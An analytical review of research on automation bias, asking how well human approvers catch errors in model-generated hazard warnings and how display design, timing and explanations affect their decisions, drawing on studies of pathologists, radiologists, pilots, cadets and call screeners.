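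Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, and that it is hard to reduce.

People seem to miss rare targets because they require more evidence before reporting one. A simpler explanation is that people who rarely find anything get used to answering "absent" quickly, but according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people didn't find more of the rare targets when Wolfe's group forced them to respond more slowly. A burst of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, did help, but people then also reported more targets that weren't there, which suggests a change in how much evidence they required. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes this as the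 current theory, in which people detect only the most obvious or typical targets when targets are rare.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on drifting attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and tracked how often participants' minds wandered. Their explanation would also explain why slower responses didn't help, since extra time is no use to someone who isn't paying attention.

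An approver's search target is a mistake by the machine. ShakeAlert produced one wholly false event among 95, so someone reviewing its output would be searching at about 1 percent prevalence. If Wolfe's figures applied, that person would miss about 30 percent of the false events, compared with 7 percent if false events were as common as real ones. Improving the software could therefore make the approver worse at catching the remaining errors. The approver would probably still reject an absurd alert but might approve a plausible false one.

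This is an extrapolation from simple images to alerts, and it won't hold for every hazard. Most US tornado warnings are false, so an approver who reviewed them would often see false ones. Tornadoes with no algorithm alarm are rare, so the low-prevalence effect would make omission errors more likely than commission errors.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge's paper is mainly about how automation changes the work left to people. In the industrial plants she wrote about, engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators. Operators also have to take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than usual. But skills fade without use, and someone who has only watched the process may be no better than a beginner.

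The operator also starts without a clear picture of what is happening. Bainbridge reported that people who ran a process by hand often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An emergency manager who wakes at 4 a.m. to a request for a flood alert has to decide with hardly any of that background.

Experienced staff can hide the problem for years. In 1983, many people who monitored automated plants had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack those skills. US tornado forecasters still study storms and draw the warnings themselves, so they get regular practice. If software drafted every warning, today's forecasters could probably judge the drafts well, but their successors would have drawn few warnings of their own to compare the drafts with.

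Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in using people as monitors at all, and called the job "an impossible task". If an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't check those decisions by making them again. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and when they disagree with the computer, it is unclear which decision to accept.

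People can sometimes check automated hazard warnings. Seismologists, for example, can check ShakeAlert's conclusions once they have a few minutes. Bainbridge's objection applies more strongly to a model that finds patterns no forecaster can see, because the forecaster has no independent way to work out the answer.

Her paper offers more argument and examples than measurements, and it doesn't estimate how quickly people lose their skills, but it has held up well. In a later review also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits her with predicting problems that went on to cause accidents, and considers those problems still unresolved.

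### When following the machine makes sense

Anyone who relies on an imperfect system will sometimes make a mistake by following it. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that such mistakes don't by themselves prove complacency. A person with several things to watch should look less often at a source that rarely fails, and will then miss some failures even with the best possible strategy. To show that someone monitored badly, a researcher must first work out what good monitoring would have been. The same objection applies to automation bias, which researchers often measure by counting errors as if the right number were zero.

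Skitka's results look different by this standard. A student who always followed the aid and never checked a gauge would have got 88 of 100 events right, more than the 83.7 averaged by students who relied on the gauges alone. Students with the aid averaged 88.7, barely more than if they had always followed it.

They could have done even better by using both the aid and the gauges. If they had kept their results on the 88 events the aid handled correctly, and matched the other group on the 12 it got wrong, they would have averaged about 95. They fell about six events short of that, which is a fairer measure of their bias than the number of times the aid misled them. Even this measure may overstate their bias, because it assumes they could have watched the gauges as closely as the other group without losing any of the aid's benefit.

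However, someone who checks less for a good reason should benefit from it, and these students showed little benefit. They didn't track the target any better or feel that the task took less effort. The pilots' false memories are also hard to reconcile with a deliberate decision to trust a reliable message, because a pilot who had made that decision would have had no need to remember other signs of fire.

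How much the bias matters also depends on how much harm each mistake does. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the others. If an error on the second group of events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on the first, the aid would have done more harm than good despite the higher score. The Nevada alert and the underestimated earthquake in Türkiye show how widely the harm from a warning system's mistakes can vary.

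People can also rely on an aid too little, since they tend to adjust to its advice by less than they should. The same person could underuse an aid in routine cases, where its advice would improve their judgement, and rely on it too much in the few cases where the raw data plainly contradict it. Measuring only how often the person agrees with the aid would not reveal either problem.

An approver who passes a false alert isn't necessarily biased. If the model is nearly always right, the evidence against the alert is weak and the hazard is deadly, releasing it may have been the best decision available. But this is a problem for the agency, because an approval step that never stops an alert only adds delay.

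## Do expert reviewers catch model errors in high-stakes work?

Experts catch model errors, probably more than laypeople do, but they also let many through. The founding experiments on automation bias tested pilots and students in simulators. Recent studies have tested doctors, military cadets, child-welfare staff and others. Some of these reviewers accepted most of a machine's mistakes, while others accepted few.

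Part of the difference comes from how researchers count. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts a machine's advice in 7 cases out of 100. If the machine was wrong in 50 of the 100 cases, the reviewer missed 14 percent of its errors, but if it was wrong in only 10, the reviewer missed 70 percent. How well the same people do without the machine also matters, because they may get a hard case wrong either way.

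### How often wrong advice changes an expert's answer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 professionals who examine tissue samples. Nearly all were pathologists, and just over half had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then again after a two-week break, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The AI estimates, including the mistaken ones, came from a real model.

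The estimate matters because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers used a 25 percent cut-off and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of it.

With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But the AI didn't help them get on the right side of the cut-off. Of the 560 estimates they made with its help, 38 moved from the right side to the wrong side in line with a wrong AI estimate, and 29 moved the other way in line with a correct one. Issuing an alert is also a yes-or-no decision, so a model could improve an approver's estimate of a river's height overall but sometimes move it to the wrong side of the warning threshold.

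The study's 7 percent rate of automation bias is the 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right, so the pathologists gave in to more than 7 percent of the AI's errors. For example, if the AI had been on the wrong side of the cut-off for 5 of the 20 images, they would have followed it in 38 of 140 cases, or 27 percent.

However, the AI may not have caused all 38 changes, because no comparison group repeated the task without it. People's estimates by eye vary from day to day, so some that were close to 25 percent would probably have crossed that threshold anyway.

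Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency of people to shift their estimates toward a number they have seen. On average, the pathologists gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. A pathologist who first said 20 percent and then saw 40 percent from the AI would typically revise their estimate to about 29 percent, which is above the cut-off.

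Giving advice nearly half the weight is reasonable if the adviser is about as good as you are and reached its answer independently. But the pathologists still moved their answers toward the AI's estimates when those estimates were poor, though by less.

Under the ten-second limit, the weight on the AI's estimate rose to 0.48. There were 19 harmful changes with the limit and 19 without, but their average error was larger with it (27.8 points instead of 19.4). With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt surer of their AI-assisted answers relied on it more, so an approver's confidence may be weak evidence that they have checked.

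An older experiment with radiologists found a much stronger effect. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists thought the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the results:

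| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, so we can't tell from them how the radiologists would have done alone. But this could explain a fall to 20 percent only if radiologists were very poor at reading mammograms unaided.

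The gap between the two experiments shrinks when both error rates are calculated with the same denominator. The very experienced radiologists gave wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion on about 16 percent of all 40 mammograms, and the least experienced on about 24 percent, compared with 7 percent for the pathologists. The remaining difference may be partly because the pathologists had already judged every image without the AI.

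In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably a tenfold rise in the odds), while wrong advice pushed accuracy below that of unaided decisions, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Bad advice can therefore lead people to make mistakes they would have avoided on their own.

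### Doctors and language models

Language models write fluent, confident explanations, which could make their mistakes more persuasive than a wrong number on a screen. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's list of possible diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less-experienced doctors but not of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of the improvement disappeared.

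The doctors who benefited most from the model were therefore also the most vulnerable to its errors. A warning centre would face the same trade-off if it gave junior staff a language model so that they could cover the night shift.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and fail to benefit from a model that performs better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

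*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of the language model GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and that the benefits may be greater when doctors are also trained to use AI. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest, but doctors lose more by ignoring a model as models get better.

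The best evidence against widespread copying comes from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than guessing at identifying which doctors' notes came from consultations that used the chatbot. The researchers also found no significant differences in the doctors' diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans.

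The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker evidence that the doctors would catch its errors. A doctor could accept a wrong diagnosis once a month and their notes would look the same overall. The comparison also doesn't measure how often the chatbot was wrong or how often a doctor overruled it.

### Experts and laypeople

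*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) directly compared trained and untrained people on a military task. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university, to match the cadets.

Participants looked at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and had ten seconds or less to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

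The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could verify the answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0 percent), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9 percent). These totals include trials where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for cadets.

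Even these higher rates may be too low. The paper describes counting trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals look closer to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. For the cadets, 236 people doing five rounds each, with four AI conditions out of nine, would give about 524 trials. If the totals do include all those rounds, some of the wrong advice matched a mistake the person had already made, so they had no right answer to abandon.

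The same problem affects the study's finding on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. But only about half of the trials should have had correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine tenths of it. More likely, many had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets' advantage over the public looks real, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 percent in the practice rounds to the public's 52 percent. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. AI was also much more familiar in 2025, when the cadets took part,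 than in 2022, when the public did.

The cadets switched answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when told it was still being tested (4.6 percent). The public switched about equally often in both cases. An approver with training similar to the cadets' might rely less on a flood model if a note explained that it had never been tested on a similar river.

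Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with laypeople only. They recruited 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Seven figures counted towards the results, and four of them were wrong. How many errors people caught depended heavily on the type:

| Type of error | Share caught |
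|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so people could have used them to find the last kind of error. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so we can't tell whether automation bias explains the 31 percent. One result suggests that people found the rules difficult. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but only someone who understood a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions would know that, and only 21 percent of people accepted it. They did at least as badly when the AI was right as when it was wrong, which looks more like a lack of knowledge than too much trust.

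Participants with more negative attitudes to AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

Beck and colleagues also asked half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This extra work made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their accuracy barely changed. The same could happen in a warning centre where an approver can release an alert with one click but must write an explanation to reject it.

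Results from online volunteers may overstate automation bias in experts. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at why studies of AI systems that explain their advice disagree about automation bias. They counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, experts did tasks from their own work.

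Among the studies that found automation bias, five asked online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested experts on tasks that weren't part of their jobs. The three that had experts do something like their real work found much weaker bias. These groups add up to ten studies, not nine, so the counts are slightly inexact. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations properly.

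That explanation is plausible, but there were few studies, and they also differed in their tasks, AI systems and ways of measuring bias. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts for whom the system was meant. Two other results count against the explanation. Beck's online workers often spent longer on the task than the researchers expected, and offering them a bonus didn't help. Dratsch's radiologists were reading mammograms, a task much like their real work, and still followed many wrong suggestions, though they might have been more careful if a patient had depended on their answers.

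### Having something to check against

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault at a child-welfare agency. The software scored reports of possible abuse or neglect, and the agency's call screeners decided which reports to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and showed the screeners wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) compared those scores with the ones the software should have shown.

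The screeners often overrode scores that were too low. They couldn't see a case's true score, but they were more likely to send the case for investigation when that score was higher than the one displayed. Later outcomes also supported their choices. Of the investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 and a higher true score, more than half led to services for the family.

The screeners had evidence that didn't depend on the faulty calculation. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the errors involved families' earlier contact with child welfare, and that the screeners could look up the correct records themselves. They also drew on their experience and information from outside the system. Similarly, someone approving flood alerts could check the raw gauge readings and see that a gauge is stuck.

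The study is more persuasive than a simulation because the screeners were doing real work with real families. But unlike in an experiment, researchers know what happened only in the cases the screeners chose to investigate. If a score was far too low and nobody questioned it, researchers never learned the outcome, so the study can't measure what share of errors the screeners caught.

The agency seems to have done somewhat better after it introduced the software, even though the software made errors. The share of investigated referrals that led to a new case or were connected to an open one rose from 37 to 44 percent, though other changes at the agency could also have contributed.

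Extra evidence may not help people who can't judge it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told non-specialists that a language model was usually but not always correct, then asked them to assess its answers. After researching the questions online, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. A search may turn up material that seems to fit an answer, and people need some knowledge of the subject to notice evidence that doesn't fit.

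Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They found the advantage probably came from people who already knew things the model didn't. Those people could answer the questions they knew and follow the model on the rest, without spotting a flaw in its reasoning.

That strategy could work for an approver too, but it becomes less useful as models receive more information. It should stay useful longest for information that no model has received, such as a phone report from someone who can see the river.

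### When a person and a machine do better together

A person and a machine combined in an approval step should ideally do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference, about 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), is usually considered small.

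The results behind this average depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people were better, but adding a person tended to make it worse when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are weaker at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI, so more of their changes turn right answers into wrong ones.

This would favour keeping a tornado forecaster, who can combine radar with ground reports, over adding a human approver to ShakeAlert, whose detections are nearly always real earthquakes.

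The overall result shouldn't count too heavily against approval, though. Recchia and colleagues point out that the losses were in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect. Approving an alert is a decision, so the first point counts against approval. But an average difference in performance is little evidence of which mistakes people prevented. An agency might accept a few more small errors from an approver who would stop a false order to evacuate a city.

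The better of the two may also be impractical. A person might judge one river better than a flood model does, but nobody can watch 20,000 rivers at once.

### Does routine use of AI wear skill away?

Bainbridge warned that automation erodes skill, but she had few measurements to support this. Colonoscopies have since provided some. Many doctors who perform them now use software that marks possible polyps on the video in real time, and hospitals already record how often each doctor finds polyps.

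In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after experienced doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it. The share fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The study was observational, so other differences between the two periods, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI, may have caused some of the fall.

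Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
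|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before they first used it, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies may be compatible. Budzyń's group measured unassisted colonoscopies during a period when the doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, it may have more to do with attention than with lost knowledge, as when someone used to working with a second observer looks less carefully when alone.

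The Norwegian study also can't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall Budzyń's group reported. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. They may also have been improving with practice, which would hide any harm from the software.

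Budzyń's design is the closer match for a warning centre. Forecasters would use a model on most days and have to manage without it when a data feed failed, perhaps during a storm, rather than give it up for months at a time. They would also get much less practice than these doctors, since a busy endoscopist performs hundreds of colonoscopies a year and a tsunami scientist may wait years for a large wave.

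### From clinics to warning centres

Hardly any of these studies combine the conditions an approver faces: rare errors, very little time and a message that nobody can take back. Errors were far more common in the studies than in a good warning system, because studying rare errors requires many more cases. The radiologists in Dratsch's study each saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. If the suggestions had been wrong as rarely as ShakeAlert is wholly wrong, about once in 95 events, each radiologist would have needed to read more than 1,100 mammograms to see 12 errors.

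People find rare things harder to spot, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of errors from a very accurate warning system than they did in these experiments. The radiologists' trust was based on only ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas an approver may have seen hundreds. The experiments' error rates are much more realistic for tornado warnings, where false alarms are common.

The cadets, and the pathologists for half of their images, had about as little time as an earthquake approver would, but their mistakes harmed nobody. The call screeners and endoscopists could harm people by making mistakes, though these could sometimes be corrected later. For example, after a needless referral, a social worker could visit the family and decide not to open a case. An agency can also correct a false alert, but only after people have read it and perhaps started driving.

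Higher stakes could make approvers check more carefully. They could also make approvers more willing to release a doubtful alert, since approvers may fear a missed flood more than a false alarm. They would then let through more of the machine's false alarms than the experiments suggest.

The catch rates therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often an approver would catch errors, but the differences between types of error are more likely to apply to approvers. Beck's participants easily noticed a wrong digit but rarely noticed a figure that broke a rule. An approver would probably notice that an alert named the wrong county. They would be much less likely to notice that a plausible flood forecast relied on an outdated map of the riverbed, unless they knew the river well or had another forecast to compare it with.

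## How does showing model output beside raw observations change the decision?

An agency worried about automation bias can show the radar image or seismogram on the same screen as the model's conclusion, in the hope that the approver will notice when the two conflict. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical "safety valve" for software that fails in situations its designers didn't foresee.

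The students who had accurate gauges in front of them still followed about two thirds of the computer's wrong recommendations, so seeing the evidence clearly isn't enough to prevent these errors. But other differences between displays could matter, such as whether checking takes a glance or requires opening several menus, and whether the computer describes the situation or recommends an action. Displays also differ in whether the computer's output appears before or after the person has formed a view, and whether the computer explains how it reached its answer.

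Researchers have tested all of these choices, but none of the experiments below involved people who issue public warnings. The closest gave airline pilots weather maps and an uncertain forecast. The others used a simulated chemical plant, aircraft icing, X-rays of dogs, and online tasks about meals, flats and mazes, so applying their results to a warning centre is an extrapolation.

### Pilots who read the same storm differently

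Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Every pilot could open the same maps of radar, winds and turbulence, with current conditions and a one-hour forecast. The researchers varied only how much the computer helped, with ten pilots using each version:

- In the sketching version, pilots built a route themselves, one leg at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time.
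- In the request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer suggested a route as soon as the case began, and pilots could still use the other tools.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route and all 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the request and automatic versions took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six flew farther north. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

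Nearly all the pilots in every group had looked at the radar, but the suggestion changed what they used it for. The sketchers had to zoom in and pick the next leg, which made them notice how near it ran to the storm and wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the suggested route on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm, and accepted it.

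All of those routes were acceptable. The third case was harder, because the software treated the forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe storms that might grow together. One sketcher chose this poor route, compared with three pilots using the request version and four using the automatic version. With groups this small, a gap of one against four would arise about 30 percent of the time even if the designs made no difference, so the first case is much better evidence of an effect.

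The third case helps explain how people come to accept bad advice. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic version worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, more than in either other group. Several of them drew the better western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and then accepted the computer's suggestion without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for this. I think the pilots' behaviour supports that view, because they checked a good deal but held the alternative to a higher standard than the computer's suggestion.

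Pilots without suggestions made other mistakes. In the second case, four of these ten pilots went south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the ten never opened the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion, 19 went north. A forecaster working only from raw observations could likewise overlook something a model would have taken into account.

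### When people bother to check

In the flight-planning experiment, the data were easy to open but hard to interpret. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied the opposite case, in which the data gave a clear answer but took time to access. Volunteers ran a simulated chemical plant where an automatic monitor showed a red light when it classified a container of product as faulty. They had five seconds to respond while also doing arithmetic for another task.

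The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true, the positive predictive value (PPV), from 10 to 90 percent by changing how often containers were faulty. They didn't change how well the monitor distinguished good containers from faulty ones. Volunteers practised with feedback and then learned the true figures, so they knew how far to trust the alarms.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, an extreme cry-wolf effect. In the next experiment, another 80 students could spend about eight seconds opening an image from a menu that always showed correctly whether the alarm was true. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, and students checked most alarms even when 90% were false.

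They checked much less when alarms were usually right. At a PPV of 90 percent, following the alarm without looking became the commonest response. The table compares the students' results with what they could have achieved by ignoring every alarm (at the two lower PPVs) or following every alarm (at the two higher ones):

| Share of alarms that were true | Correct responses without ever checking | Correct responses students achieved with access to the data |
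|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

At 90 percent, the students gained nothing from access to perfect evidence. They did slightly worse than someone who followed every alarm, probably because they let some alarms time out while they were busy.

The pay scheme penalised both kinds of mistake equally, so the students had no financial reason to check doubtful alarms at 10 percent and accept them at 90. They seem to have minded missing a faulty container more than reworking a good one. An approver who fears a missed tornado more than a false alert would probably behave the same way, checking much more carefully before rejecting an alarm than before releasing one.

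When the check took 14 seconds instead of eight, a further 60 students checked only slightly less often. Adding a third task had a larger effect. Busier students followed most alarms without checking once 70 percent were true, and when only 10 percent were true, some went back to ignoring alarms. This suggests that staff at a warning centre could respond to the same screen quite differently on a quiet shift than on a night with six storms.

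The checks also took time from other work. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, students with access to the data completed about 19 percent fewer arithmetic orders than students without it. Wiczorek and Manzey describe the same dilemma in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, where ignoring alarms harms safety but checking them all reduces productivity. One response is to grade the alarms by how likely they are to be true, so that people can decide which ones are worth checking.

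Manzey and colleagues see no real need for a person when nobody can check a system's alarms, more than half of the alarms are true, and a false alarm and a miss do equal harm. In that case, they would automate the response. Where a miss does much more harm, they recommend firm orders to act on every alarm, as airliner crews have for collision warnings. An approver who gets only a model's verdict on an earthquake is in roughly the position of someone who can't check the alarms.

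Radar and seismograms are rarely as conclusive as the image in this experiment. Checking ambiguous evidence is less rewarding, so approvers might do it even less often than the students did, or learn little when they do.

### Describing the hazard or recommending an action

In a cockpit, a status display shows the problem, such as ice on the tail, and leaves the pilot to choose a response, while a command display shows which response to make, such as raising the flaps. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither.

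The aid imitated a "smart icing system" (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which uses the whole aircraft as the sensor by measuring how ice is changing its performance and handling. This can help pilots because ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, and few pilots have much experience with ice on the tail.

Accurate information from either a status or a command display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots using either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

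A likely reason is that a pilot who reads a description still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that the description doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving. A pilot given a command has less to work out. However, the status display was also model output, and pilots who trusted it could still be misled.

A tornado probability describes the situation, while a finished warning with a "send" button is close to a command. The 2001 results would favour showing the approver the probability before the draft, but with nine pilots in each group, they give little indication of how large the advantage would be. An approver who has to turn a probability into a warning also loses some of the time the draft was meant to save.

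### Judging before seeing the model

The obvious way to keep people from anchoring on the model's answer is to hide it until they have given their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's results, and could then change it.

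The AI gave each finding a confidence score and added a red triangle if the score reached 60 percent. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 71 percent of the flagged findings, compared with 65 percent among those who judged first. The effect is clearest just either side of the cut-off:

| AI's confidence in the finding | Reported by radiologists who saw the AI at once | Reported by radiologists who judged first |
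|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (red triangle) | 48% | 40% |

Scores of 59 and 60 percent mean almost the same thing, but the triangle made a visible difference. It didn't cause the whole jump from 20 to 48 percent, since those who judged first also reported more of the findings above the line, and they hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the AI. The first group's additional jump beyond theirs is the better estimate of anchoring. A warning display that turns a storm red at a set probability could have a similar effect on storms near the line.

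Anchoring helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. For the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree, the results were as follows:

| | Saw the AI at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

If these differences are real, seeing the AI's output immediately produces more correct diagnoses whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. This AI was right about 94 percent of the time across all findings, and did better alone than either group of radiologists did with its help. Judging before seeing the output therefore makes sense mainly where the AI's errors do much more harm than its correct advice does good. The groups were small, and the gap between 62 and 66 percent could easily be due to chance.

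The radiologists who judged first barely used the AI afterwards. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers and deferred to it in only about 5 percent of the cases where it disagreed with them. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells gave an AI's figure nearly half the weight, but they had made their own estimates two weeks earlier. The radiologists had only just answered, and people are often reluctant to reverse a decision they have just made. Judging first may therefore anchor people on their own answer instead of the AI's.

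Judging first didn't appear to take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual times varied so much that the study could have missed a modest difference. Fogliato and colleagues also found minimal anchoring for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully. They made that comparison only after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence that anchoring would also be minimal for tornado warnings.

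In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested similar designs on 199 people online. Participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. The researchers call these designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they push people to think the problem through.

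Taken together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who already enjoy effortful thinking. Fogliato's group reports that forcing designs have also slowed people down in other research. If an agency imposed one on a busy shift, staff might click through the first step to reach the second.

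### Explanations

An approver who can see how a model reached its answer might notice when the answer is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a version of this idea in experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula, including the weight on each feature, while others saw only the predicted price.

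People who saw the model's simple formula were better at predicting what the model would do. But they didn't make better use of its predictions, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as badly overpricing a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the formula had given people too much to look at. When they pointed out the unusual features in a later experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared.

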